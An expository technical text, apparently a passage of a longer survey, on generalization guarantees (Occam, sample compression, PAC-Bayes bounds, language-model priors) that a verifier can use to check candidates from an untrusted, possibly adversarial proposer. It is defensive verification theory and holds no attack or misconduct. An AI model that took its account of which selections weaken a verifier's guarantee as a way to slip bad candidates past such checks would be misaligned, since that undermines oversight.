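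Shalizi's example starts by numbering all possible rules in order. The search may use only the rules whose serial number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of data points n. There are about n/ln n such primes. If one of these rules classifies all the data correctly, the chance that this happens with a true risk of q or more is at most about

(n/ln n)·(1 − q)^n,

which soon becomes tiny as n grows.

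For n = 2,000 there are 303 such primes, and a perfect score gives a bound of 0.43% with δ = 0.05. Yet the rules are very long. If programs are numbered from shortest to longest, the rule for m = 7 already takes about 2.3 million bits. The 20-bit program has a weaker guarantee because δ is divided among far more candidates.

The computer scientist Ming Li replied to arguments of this type in a discussion begun by Leuenberger (2024), *Occam's razor justification, missing page number*. If an argument favors only a few "complex" hypotheses, then they have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces them. Shalizi's rules have low complexity in this sense because the formula and the value of m are enough to specify any of them. This reply preserves the claim that the favored rules are short, but it also concedes the main point, because a rule is then short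 if it belongs to a small set that someone can specify in advance, however elaborate the rule is.

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann pushes the objection further in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). He proves a theorem very similar to the 1987 one which, under the same interpretation, would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that prefers complex hypotheses. An Occam algorithm considers the C simplest hypotheses, while the opposite algorithm considers the C most complex. Because both consider the same number of hypotheses, they require the same sample size. In an abstract of the argument, Herrmann adds that learning also requires the restricted set to contain an approximately correct hypothesis. He calls the condition that ensures this a similarity property of the hypothesis spaces, and considers it the unstated assumption on which the argument for Occam's razor mostly depends.

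Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* that the two algorithms are not equivalent. If descriptions can be arbitrarily long, there are no "most complex" ones. One could keep only the shortest description of each hypothesis, but finding it can be NP-hard. They also reject the claim that Occam algorithms need a similarity property. The length limit ℓ^c·n^α is never below ℓ, so the set an Occam algorithm considers always includes the correct rule.

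An anti-Occam algorithm with the same guarantee would have to consider every rule above some length, which is nearly all of them. For example, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions of ten yes-or-no inputs, and at most about 2²¹ of them have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer. Excluding those short rules still leaves almost all 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, so the penalty is the one for 1,024 bits.

Shalizi doubts that it is fair to call anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined. They seem well-defined to him once the representation of hypotheses is fixed, and Occam algorithms depend on the representation too. Keinath-Esmail and Louis themselves think this part of their reply does not refute Herrmann's general argument. They agree that the theorem gives no reason to believe simpler hypotheses, and they quote Judea Pearl's 1978 remark that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

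### What survives of the case for simplicity

Shalizi and Herrmann are right about the validity of the bound. The proof uses only the weights and the fact that they were fixed in advance. A verifier could give more weight to long programs, or to programs with few occurrences of the letter "e", and it would still falsely accept a candidate with probability at most δ.

The weights do affect whether the verifier can accept anything useful. If good candidates have tiny weights, it will reject them or need an impractical number of test cases. The reply by Keinath-Esmail and Louis is partly persuasive here. A search limited to Shalizi's serial numbers succeeds only if a good rule happens to have one, which there is no reason to expect. A search by length can try descriptions from shortest to longest until it reaches a good rule, without knowing anything else about it.

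This advantage depends on the good rule being reasonably short in the chosen language. Fewer than one in 16 million functions of ten yes-or-no inputs have a description below 1,000 bits in any given code. If all functions were equally likely to be correct, favoring short descriptions would not help. It often helps in practice, presumably because people choose languages in which the things they want are easy to express.

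Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity without assuming that the truth is simple, arguing that unequal weights gain a lot in lucky cases and lose little in unlucky ones. Suppose a verifier gives equal weight to all files of exactly 400 bits, so that each has a penalty of 26.5 points. If the verifier instead allows every length up to 511 bits and adds a 9-bit header for the length, the penalty for a 400-bit file rises to 26.8 points, but an 11-bit file has a penalty of only 6.5. Sterkenburg makes the argument for classes of hypotheses, where VC dimension measures simplicity in a way that doesn't depend on the language. With 100 nested classes of VC dimension 1 to 100, the error term for the 25th class is about half of what it would be if the learner treated the largest class as a whole.

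This seems the best justification available, and it is enough for a verifier. It supports short descriptions as a sensible default for someone who does not know where the good candidates are. If the default is poor, the verifier misses good candidates but does not accept more bad ones.

### When the shortest program must fit noisy data

The 1987 theorem assumes that every label is correct. Real test sets contain errors, and a program that agrees with every label must reproduce them. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, analyzed a learner that always returns the shortest program that fits the sample exactly.

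Suppose a short rule gives the right answers, but each label has a 10% chance of being flipped at random. In a sample of 2,000 cases, about 200 labels are wrong. A program could contain the short rule and a list of the 200 exceptions. If it takes 64 bits to identify a case, the list needs 12,800 bits. This program would do about as well as the short rule on new cases, because they would rarely be on the list.

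There is a much shorter way to fit the sample. Imagine a long numbered series of random functions, each of which flips the rule's answer on a random 10% of all possible cases. The chance that a given function flips exactly the 200 mislabeled cases in the sample and none of the other 1,800 is

0.1²⁰⁰ × 0.9¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 2⁻⁹³⁸.

A set of roughly 2⁹³⁸ functions is therefore likely to include one that fits, and giving that function's number takes about 938 bits. Manoj and Srebro prove that a suitable series exists and that a fixed-length program can generate it if its running time is not limited.

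The function that fits also needlessly flips about 10% of the answers on new cases. A new label then differs from the program's answer if exactly one of them is flipped, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. The short rule alone would differ only from the 10% of new labels that are wrong. Manoj and Srebro show that for random label noise at rate L, the error of the shortest exactly fitting program tends to 2L(1 − L) as the sample grows. If the noise is not independent of the cases, the limit can be higher, but at 10% noise it is at most 28%. Manoj and Srebro call this "tempered" overfitting because the program is worse than the best rule but still better than guessing.

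The Occam bound is lower for the better candidate here. If the short rule takes 100 bits and disagrees with 10% of the sample, its bound is 23.4%. The exactly fitting program needs at least 938 bits more, which raises its bound to about 30% despite its perfect score. A verifier that requires a perfect score would reject the short rule and accept the program that memorized the errors. It should instead accept or reject candidates based on the sum of empirical risk and penalty.

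## Sample compression: charging for the data a proposal was built from

An Occam bound needs a code chosen independently of the sample. That rules out many useful candidates, because a learning algorithm often builds its rule directly from a few of the examples. Sample compression bounds allow such candidates. They include a penalty for each example used to build the candidate, and they use its error on only the remaining examples.

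### Rebuilding a candidate from a few examples

*Relating Data Compression and Learnability* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1986) splits a learning algorithm into two parts. A compressor looks at all n labeled examples and selects k of them. A reconstructor receives only those k and turns them into a candidate, which must correctly label every example in the sample, including the n − k that the reconstructor never saw. *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Floyd and Warmuth, 1995) also describes an extension in which the compressor sends b bits along with the k examples.

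Their standard example is learning a rectangle. Points in the plane are labeled "yes" if they lie inside some unknown rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides, and "no" otherwise. The compressor keeps the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest "yes" points, and the reconstructor draws the smallest rectangle around them. This rectangle contains every "yes" point in the sample, and it contains no "no" points because it lies inside the unknown rectangle. Four examples are enough however large the sample is. Floyd and Warmuth note that this is not data compression in the usual sense, because the four examples let us recover the labels of the other points only if we are given the points themselves.

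Other familiar algorithms work the same way. A support vector machine separates two groups of points with the boundary farthest from both, and only the nearest points, called support vectors, determine that boundary. *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2024) states that at most d + 1 support vectors are needed when there are d input variables. Floyd and Warmuth also show that any algorithm that changes its rule only after a mistake, and makes at most k mistakes on any sequence of examples, gives a scheme that stores at most k examples.

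An untrusted proposer can act as the compressor. It submits a list of k examples and b bits, and the verifier runs the reconstructor on them. The reconstructor has to be fixed before the sample is drawn, like the code in an Occam bound, but the proposer can choose the k examples however it likes.

### A union over subsets

Once we fix k positions in the sample, say the first, fourth and ninth, and a string of b bits, the string and the examples at those positions determine one candidate. The other n − k examples had no influence on this candidate, so they are a fresh test of it. If its true risk is above ε, it gets all of them right with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−k).

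The proposer can choose among C(n, k) sets of positions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and among 2^b strings. By the union bound, the chance that any of these choices gives a candidate that has true risk above ε and still gets all the left-out examples right is at most

2^b · C(n, k) · (1 − ε)^(n−k).

Littlestone and Warmuth proved this in 1986. Setting it equal to δ gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that the reconstructor can build from k examples and b bits, and that makes no error on the other examples, satisfies

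R(h) ≤ 1 − ( δ / (2^b · C(n, k)) )^(1/(n−k)).

With k = 0 this is an Occam bound for descriptions of b bits.

Suppose n = 1,000, k = 20, b = 0 and δ = 0.05, and the candidate gets the other 980 examples right. There are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose the 20 examples, and the bound is 9.6%. If someone had instead set aside 20 examples at random, built a candidate from them and tested it on the other 980, the bound would have been 0.3%. Almost all of the 9.6% therefore comes from the freedom to choose which 20 examples to use.

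The candidate's bound loosens only slightly if k is not fixed in advance. Allowing any number of examples up to 20 adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point, since there are far fewer smaller subsets than subsets of 20. If there is no limit, the verifier can divide δ equally among the 1,000 sizes from 0 to 999, which raises the bound for a candidate that uses 20 examples to 10.2%.

The bound is looser when the order of the examples matters. Suppose a prompt consists of 20 worked examples from the sample, and the language model that receives it was finished before anyone drew the sample. If the model's answers depend on the order of the examples, there are 20! times as many possible prompts, and the bound rises to 13.4%.

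When a candidate makes a few errors, Littlestone and Warmuth treat each misclassified example as if it were stored too, and add enough information to distinguish these examples from the ones used to build the candidate. For a candidate built from 20 examples that gets five others wrong, with both numbers fixed in advance, the bound on the error rate is 12.3%. Hoeffding's inequality applied to the 980 left-out examples gives 22.9%.

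Sharper bounds exist for "stable" schemes, such as support vector machines, in which removing examples that the compressor did not select never changes the result. These bounds rely on the selection rule, so a verifier can use them only if it runs the compressor itself. The union bound over subsets holds for any selection, including a malicious one.

### What memorizing costs

The bound rises quickly with the number of stored examples. The values below are for n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, with k fixed in advance and no extra bits.

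| Examples stored | Highest true risk if all others are right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 30.3% |
| 228 | 50.1% |
| 500 | 75.0% |

A spam filter could store every spam message in the sample and let everything else through. If 100 of the 1,000 messages are spam, the filter makes no errors on the sample and its risk bound is 30.3%. It would catch a new spam message only if the message repeated a stored one, so its true risk is about 10%. The bound is loose, but a verifier that requires a risk below 5% correctly rejects the filter. If half the messages are spam, the filter stores 500 of them and its bound is 75%, higher than the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

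A proposer can't lower the bound by hiding what it memorized from the sample. The reconstructor builds the candidate only from stored examples and extra bits, and the bound counts both. If a proposer trains a model on all 1,000 examples and then claims that 20 are enough, the verifier builds a candidate from those 20 and evaluates it instead of the trained model.

The number of bits needed to identify a stored example does not depend on the example's length, because the verifier already has the data. Twenty long documents could take millions of bits to write out, which would make an Occam bound vacuous, but identifying them among 1,000 takes only 138 bits. Each stored example also leaves one fewer test case. Going from 20 stored examples to 21 raises the bound by 0.36 points, about as much as six extra bits would.

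Sample compression can give a much tighter bound than describing the candidate directly. For a linear classifier with 10 input variables, stored as eleven 32-bit numbers, a perfect score on 10,000 cases gives an Occam bound of 2.4%. A support vector machine can rebuild its classifier from at most 11 examples, which lowers the bound to 0.9%.

A sample compression bound can also be looser than the ordinary union bound. Floyd and Warmuth describe a compression scheme for any finite list of rules, based on an algorithm that predicts by majority vote among the rules that have fit every example so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so for a list of a million rules the scheme stores at most 19 examples. With n = 1,000, the resulting bound on the error rate is 9.2%, while the union bound gives 1.7% for any rule on the list that fits all the examples.

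### Whether every learnable class has a small scheme

Littlestone and Warmuth showed that a class of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable if it has a compression scheme of fixed size. A class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension d is finite, so they also asked the converse question of whether every class with finite d has a scheme whose size depends only on d, however large the sample. Floyd and Warmuth found schemes of size d for "maximum" classes, which produce as many patterns of answers on every finite set of cases as their VC dimension permits. The claim that a size proportional to d is enough for every class became known as the sample compression conjecture.

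For almost thirty years, nobody could rule out that some classes of finite VC dimension need more and more stored examples as the sample grows. Moran and Yehudayoff (2015), in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes*, ruled this out by constructing a scheme of size 2^O(d) for any class of VC dimension d. Their reconstructor takes a majority vote among several rules. They first show that some weighted mixture of rules gives a clear majority for the right label on every example. They then show that a small random selection of rules from the mixture keeps the majority right. The number of rules selected depends on the VC dimension of the "dual" class, in which rules and examples swap roles. That dimension can be exponentially larger than d.

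Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, reduced the size to O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) bits. Their scheme avoids the dual class by using stored examples to specify which rules get a vote:

1. Before seeing the sample, the compressor and reconstructor agree on an order for all the rules in the class.
2. Most of the stored examples serve only to divide the class into groups, without their labels. Two rules are in the same group if they give the same answers on all these examples.
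3. The first rule in each group gets a vote. With w such examples there are at most (w + 1)^d groups, by the Sauer–Shelah lemma.
4. A further O(d log d) labeled examples determine the weights of the votes. The compressor repeatedly picks the example on which the current weights do worst and shifts weight toward the rules that get it right. The reconstructor repeats these updates.

The hard part of the proof is showing that a small set of examples can make the groups fine enough. A multi-agent AI system running on Gemini 4 Carbon found the proof without hints for about $344, and the human authors then simplified it.

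The original conjecture, with a size proportional to d, is still open. One proposed approach was to place each class inside a larger maximum class and use the known scheme there. *Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues, 2024) showed that this cannot work in general, because for some classes the larger class must have VC dimension exponential in d. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that a proof of the conjecture would show that the amount of information one must keep from a sample depends, up to constant factors, on the same quantity as the number of examples needed for learning.

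The conjecture is about yes-or-no rules. According to a result by Pabbaraju, which Cai and colleagues cite, some learnable classes with infinitely many possible labels have no compression scheme of bounded size.

The bound still holds for a scheme that someone already has, but the general constructions are currently far too large to use. Even for d = 1, the constants in the proof by Cai and colleagues allow more than two billion stored examples, while simple classes of that dimension, such as thresholds on a line, need only one or two. A verifier should therefore use a scheme designed for the kind of candidate it is likely to receive.

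### Compressing a finished model

"Compression" also refers to shrinking a model after training, for example by deleting weights and rounding the rest. This gives a different guarantee, in which the penalty depends on the number of bits in the compressed model, as in any Occam bound, and all n examples count as test cases because none is used to reconstruct the model.

In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) applied this to image classifiers. They trained a network with 431,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits, deleted all but 1.5% of the weights, and stored each remaining value as one of 16 numbers. The compressed network took 8.1 kibibytes. They counted its effective size as 6.2 kibibytes, because small random changes to the weights barely affected its answers, and obtained an error bound of 46%. For a larger network with an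 effective size of 350 kibibytes, the error bound on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, was 96.5%. That bound is not vacuous, because random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time, but it is far above the compressed network's measured error of about 40% on validation images.

These guarantees cover the compressed network with random noise added to its weights, not the original network, which might have memorized things that the compression removed. The same is true for compressed adaptors, the small sets of trained weights that can turn a language model into a judge. A company that wants to rely on the guarantee can deploy the compressed version, or it can run both versions on fresh inputs, which don't need labels, and measure how often they disagree. Whenever the original is wrong, either the compressed version is also wrong or the two disagree, so the original's true risk is at most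 the compressed version's true risk plus the rate of disagreement.

A model that has memorized more of its data should be harder to compress. Zhou and colleagues proved that the more a learning procedure overfits on average, the more bits it takes on average to describe its output, because a model that does better on its training examples than on new ones must retain information about which examples it was trained on. They also trained networks on images with varying shares of random labels. Every network fit its training labels perfectly and could lose half its weights with almost no effect on training accuracy, even when all the labels were random. With further pruning, accuracy fell faster in the networks that had learned more random labels. The fact that a network can be moderately pruned without losing accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it has not memorized its data.

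## PAC-Bayes bounds: charging for distance from a prior

Zhou and colleagues' guarantee for compressed networks covers a network with random noise in its weights because it comes from a PAC-Bayes bound. Such a bound covers a random choice among candidates instead of one particular candidate, and its penalty depends on how far the sample has shifted the probabilities of that choice.

### Priors and posteriors

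Before anyone draws the sample, the verifier fixes a prior P, a probability distribution over candidates. Like the code in an Occam bound, P must not depend on the sample. After seeing the sample, the proposer chooses a posterior Q, which can be any distribution over the same candidates. Despite its name, Q need not come from Bayes' rule.

Let R(Q) be the average true risk of candidates drawn from Q, and R̂(Q) their average empirical risk. The KL divergence measures how far Q is from P:

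KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) · ln( Q(h)/P(h) ).

The KL divergence KL(Q‖P) between the posterior Q and the prior P is zero if the two are the same, and infinite if Q gives weight to a candidate that has none under P. If P is uniform over M candidates and Q is uniform over k of them, the divergence is ln(M/k). It is measured in nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

David McAllester proved the first bounds of this type in the late 1990s. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) gives a modern form of McAllester's bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

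R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

For n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of 12.8 nats, the margin is 3.2 points. McAllester's early version of the bound, which Alquier (2021) reproduces in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, has larger constants and gives 4.8 points.

The Seeger–Maurer form is tighter when the empirical risk is low:

kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

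Here kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. The verifier computes the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality. In the same example, an average empirical risk of 2% gives a bound of 3.0%, compared with 5.2% from McAllester's form. If the empirical risk is zero, the bound is 0.21%.

### The proof

Maurer (2013) gives a short proof in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. It has five steps.

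1. **One candidate.** For a fixed h, take the quantity exp(n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h))), which is 1 if the two risks agree and grows as they separate. Its average over samples is at most 2√n for n ≥ 8. To see why when each case is right or wrong, multiply the probability of k errors by this quantity. The result is the probability of k errors for a candidate whose true risk is exactly k/n. The true risk of h cancels out, and the n + 1 remaining probabilities add up to roughly 1.25√n.
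2. **Average over the prior.** The limit of 2√n holds for every h, so it also holds for an average over candidates drawn from P. Because P does not depend on the sample, the two averages can trade places. Let A be the prior average on one sample. The average of A over samples is then at most 2√n.
3. **Markov's inequality.** A quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, A is at most 2√n/δ. Only this step can fail, and Q has not appeared yet, so the rest holds for all posteriors at once.
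4. **Change of measure.** For any function f and any Q, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f], where E_P is the average under P. To prove this, let P_f be the distribution proportional to P(h)·e^f(h). Writing out the definition gives KL(Q‖P_f) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + ln E_P[e^f], and a KL divergence is never negative. With f = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), the last term is ln A.
5. **Jensen's inequality.** Since kl is convex, its value at the average risks is at most its average value. Dividing by n gives the Seeger–Maurer form. McAllester's form follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)².

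The change of measure replaces the union bound. The proof controls one average under the prior P, rather than adding up a failure probability for each candidate, and then adds a penalty for moving from P to Q. The method also introduces the term ln(2√n), which is 5.3 nats for n = 10,000. Maurer shows that this line of proof requires a term of that order.

### One candidate or many similar ones

If Q puts all its weight on a single candidate h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)), which is the charge in an Occam bound. The margin is slightly larger because of the extra ln(2√n). For a 20-bit program and 2,000 test cases, it is 7.3 points instead of 6.5. Alquier also proves a version, due to Olivier Catoni, that has a constant λ in place of this term:

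R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ)) / λ.

The verifier must fix λ in advance. With M equally weighted candidates, the best λ is the same for all of them, and the bound for a single candidate is exactly the union bound.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) use a single-candidate posterior so that the guarantee applies to the one judge that a company deploys. Their most compact judge adds one trained 2-bit number to each of the 32 layers of an existing model. These additions take 576 bits to store with a separate scale for each layer, or 80 bits with one shared scale. Including the header that marks the length, the penalties for distance from the prior are 410 and 63 nats. For 10,000 test cases, McAllester's form of the bound gives margins of 14.5 and 6.0 percentage points.

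Spreading Q over several candidates helps when they behave alike. If P and Q are both uniform over a million copies of one program, the KL term in a PAC-Bayes bound is zero, whereas a union bound still includes a penalty for the million candidates. Every copy has the same risk, so the PAC-Bayes bound on the average risk also applies to each copy.

The same effect makes the bounds usable for continuous weights, where any single setting has zero prior probability and so an infinite penalty. Suppose the prior for one weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the posterior is normal with mean 1. If the posterior's standard deviation is 0.1, the KL divergence is 2.3 nats. If the network works only when the weight is accurate to about 0.001, the standard deviation must be about that small, and the divergence rises to 6.9 nats. A weight that tolerates noise therefore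 adds less to the KL divergence, which is why Zhou and colleagues could count their compressed network as smaller than its file.

### The best of N draws

A simple search draws N candidates independently from some distribution P, tests them all on the sample and keeps the best. Language models are often used this way. P is a natural choice of prior. The posterior is then the distribution of the candidate kept when the search is repeated on the same sample with new draws.

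To find the KL divergence, rank all possible candidates by their score on the sample, with some rule for breaking ties. Let u be the probability that a new draw from P ranks below a given candidate. If no candidate has much probability by itself, u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw. For the best of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1). The average of ln u under this density is −1/N, so

KL = ln N + (N − 1)·(−1/N) = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

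In general, this formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers used it as an exact equality. Suppose a proposer has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. As N grows, the best of N draws is soon the better output almost every time. The KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit.

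A verifier needs only an upper bound. For N = 1,000,000, the formula gives 12.8 nats, and the margin is 3.2 points with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. A trillion draws would raise the margin to 4.2 points. If the prior is instead uniform over all 100-token strings from a vocabulary of 50,000, the penalty for any one string is 1,082 nats and the margin is 23 points.

Both bounds are valid, but under different assumptions. The uniform penalty covers every string at once, so it holds even if the proposer read the test cases before writing. The smaller penalty is valid only if N is the true number of draws and all of them came from P without any information about the sample. If the proposer is not trusted, the verifier would have to run the sampling itself. The bound also covers only selection on the sample. When a search selects answers by a deployed verifier's scores, Balaji (2026) finds in *Certified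 by Abstention* that the error rate among accepted answers can exceed its target.

### From the average to the candidate in hand

With the smaller penalty, we also lose the bound on the risk of the winner that the search returns, and get only a bound on the average risk over the posterior. An average true risk of 5% could mean that every possible winner fails on 5% of cases, or that one winner in twenty fails on all of them and the rest never fail. The average is the right quantity if the system draws a new candidate for each decision. Leblanc and Germain (2025) point out in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* that such random draws are often unacceptable. A patient, for example, needs a consistent diagnosis.

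"Disintegrated" bounds cover a single draw. The proof changes only at the change of measure, where the ratio Q(h)/P(h) for the drawn candidate replaces the average over Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw together,

kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ≤ ( ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

*A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) traces the idea to 2007 work by Blanchard and Fleuret and by Catoni. It also gives a version that uses the Rényi divergence, so that the penalty does not depend on which candidate is drawn.

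For the best of N draws, the ratio Q(h)/P(h) is at most N, because a candidate can win only if it is among the draws, which happens with probability at most N·P(h). The charge is therefore at most ln N, about one nat more than the average charge. The same bound holds for any rule for choosing among the draws, even an adversarial one. The charge is also at most ln(1/P(h)), because Q(h) cannot exceed 1. If P produces the winning program 1% of the time, the charge is at most 4.6 nats, even after a million draws.

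The guarantees for this example compare as follows.

| Guarantee | Charge | Margin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes, best of a million | 12.8 nats | 3.2 points | The average over possible winners |
| Disintegrated, best of a million | 13.8 nats | 3.3 points | The winner of one search |
| Union bound over the million draws | 13.8 nats | 2.9 points | Every candidate drawn |
| Uniform over 100-token strings | 1,082 nats | 23 points | Every string, after any search |

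The ordinary union bound works best here. The draws don't depend on the sample, so they count as a fixed list of a million candidates, and a verifier that sees the whole list has no reason to accept a guarantee about the average. PAC-Bayes bounds are more useful when there is no such list, for instance when training adjusts continuous weights, or when the search keeps returning candidates that were already likely under the prior.

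Another way to get a fixed candidate is to let the posterior vote. When a weighted majority vote is wrong, at least half of the weight is on candidates that are wrong, so the vote's true risk is at most 2R(Q). Leblanc and Germain start from an exact relation. Let a be the average risk of candidates from Q on the cases that the vote gets right, and b their average risk on the cases it gets wrong. Then the vote's risk is

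(R(Q) − a) / (b − a).

Setting a = 0 and b = 1/2 gives the factor of 2. If R(Q) is 5% and the verifier can show that a is at least 2% and b at least 60%, the bound falls from 10% to 5.2%. In the reported experiments, this approach lowered the bounds for single classifiers by up to a factor of two compared with common alternatives, though it sometimes reduced accuracy.

### Building the prior from part of the data

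A good prior gives high probability to the candidates the search is likely to return, but one is hard to write down without looking at data. The verifier can set aside m of the n cases, build the prior from them, and compute the empirical risk and the penalty on the other n − m. The prior is independent of those n − m cases, so the proof applies to them. The posterior can still depend on all n.

Using some of the cases to build the prior leaves a smaller n in the bound. If the KL divergence from a generic prior is 1,000 nats, the margin with 10,000 cases is 22.5 points. If the verifier builds a prior from half of the cases and the divergence falls to 100 nats, the margin is 10.4 points. To reduce the margin, the split has to cut the divergence by slightly more than half. In the extreme case, the proposer does all its searching on the first half, and both prior and posterior put all their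 weight on the result. The divergence is then zero, and the procedure amounts to an ordinary test on held-out data.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried a prior of this kind in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*. They searched for prompts that make a language model detect hate speech, and their prior was the probability a model assigns to a prompt after some introductory text. When the bounds are scaled to 160 test cases and 90% confidence, the best bound on the error rate was 73% with no introductory text. It fell to 59% with a text fitted to prompts from an earlier search, and to 47% with a short human-written description of the task, which used up no data. Measured test errors were between 10% and 15%.

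### A class that PAC-Bayes bounds cannot handle

PAC-Bayes bounds give no useful guarantee for some easy learning problems. Livni and Moran (2020) prove this in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* for thresholds on the whole numbers, which are rules that answer "no" up to some number and "yes" above it. The class has VC dimension 1, and any learner that picks a threshold consistent with its sample needs fewer than 50 examples to get an error below 25% with 99% confidence.

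Livni and Moran show that for any learning algorithm, sample size and number K, there is a distribution of cases, all correctly labeled by some threshold, on which, with probability at least 1/16, either KL(Q‖P) exceeds K or the true risk exceeds 25%. This holds for every prior P, even one chosen with full knowledge of the distribution.

The proof first uses Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns in any sufficiently large structure, to find a large set of numbers on which the algorithm's answers depend almost entirely on the order of the examples and their labels, not on the examples' values. An algorithm that learns must switch from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" somewhere in this set, so its probability of answering "yes" must jump at one of the examples. If that example moves to another position between its neighbors, the jump moves with it, so the example's position can be read from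 the posterior. If there are a huge number of possible positions, no single prior can be close to the posteriors for most of them.

This argument must fix the algorithm before choosing the input distribution, because no single distribution is hard for every algorithm. A verifier who knows the distribution can choose 100 thresholds that divide the inputs into groups of about 1% each, and make the prior uniform over those thresholds. The KL divergence from the prior is then only ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

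Livni and Moran regard the size of the numbers involved as perhaps the biggest caveat to their theorem. It shows that the required sample must grow with the number of possible inputs, but only as fast as the iterated logarithm, which is the number of times one must take logarithms to get down to 1. For 2^65,536 inputs, that number is 5. On a computer with 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all thresholds gives a penalty of at most 44 nats, which means a margin of 5.1 points with 10,000 cases. The theorem limits PAC-Bayes bounds in theory, but it hardly restricts a verifier whose candidates are finite files.

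Reviewers objected that Livni and Moran's paper used a fairly loose PAC-Bayes bound. According to the NeurIPS (2020) meta-review, Livni and Moran answered that Seeger's tighter bound can fail too. This is a good answer because the KL divergence itself becomes large, so a sharper inequality that uses it does not help.

More useful responses change the prior or the divergence. For thresholds, building the prior from a separate split of the data avoids the problem. If the verifier takes its candidate thresholds from 5,000 cases, one will very probably be close to the correct threshold, and the KL divergence from a uniform prior over them is at most about 8.5 nats. The bound computed on the other 5,000 cases then has a margin of 4.1 points.

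*PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) achieves a similar effect without setting data aside. It pairs each real case with one from a ghost sample, as in the proof of the VC bound. The prior may depend on all 2n cases but not on which case in each pair is real. Thresholds produce at most 2n + 1 patterns of answers on these cases, so a prior can cover them all while keeping the KL divergence small. For a class of VC dimension d and a suitable learner, the divergence is at most d·ln(2n), or 9.9 nats for thresholds with n = 10,000. For a compression scheme that stores k examples, it is at most k·ln(2n). This gives guarantees similar to those from the VC and sample compression bounds.

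Moran also co-wrote a reply, *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Amit et al., 2022), which replaces the KL divergence with other distances. One is total variation (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of candidates. It is never more than 1, even when the KL divergence is infinite. The resulting margin is of order √(d·TV/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the sample size. This is never of a worse order than the VC bound, and it improves when Q stays close to P. The bound works for thresholds because their VC dimension is finite, but it gives no useful guarantee for a proposer that can write any program, where the VC dimension is infinite.

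## Language models as priors over prompts and programs

A PAC-Bayes bound needs a prior, and the obvious priors over texts are poor. For example, the uniform prior over 100-token strings gives a clear instruction a negative log-probability of 1,082 nats, the same as gibberish. A language model is a better prior because it already assigns a probability to every text.

### How a model sets the charge

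Given the tokens so far, a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The product of these probabilities along a text m is p(m), and the charge in the bound is

−ln p(m) = −ln p(m₁) − ln p(m₂ | m₁) − ln p(m₃ | m₁, m₂) − …

A token with probability 1/20 adds 3.0 nats to a prompt's complexity term and a one-in-a-million token adds 13.8, so fluent text has a smaller complexity term than an odd string of the same length. At an average of 3.0 nats per token, a 100-token prompt has a complexity term of 300 nats. With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.05, this reduces the margin from 23 points to 12.

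This is an Occam bound in which the language model supplies the code. For any distribution p, there is a prefix code that describes each text m in less than log₂(1/p(m)) + 1 bits. The probabilities of all the texts the proposer could submit must add up to at most 1, which they do if every text ends with the model's end-of-text token and p(m) includes that token's probability.

A bound that treats all prompts of up to L tokens alike requires a sample size of order L. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves such a bound, which holds for all these prompts at once, and shows that this dependence on length is tight. A language-model prior can give a tighter bound for some prompts only by giving a looser one for others.

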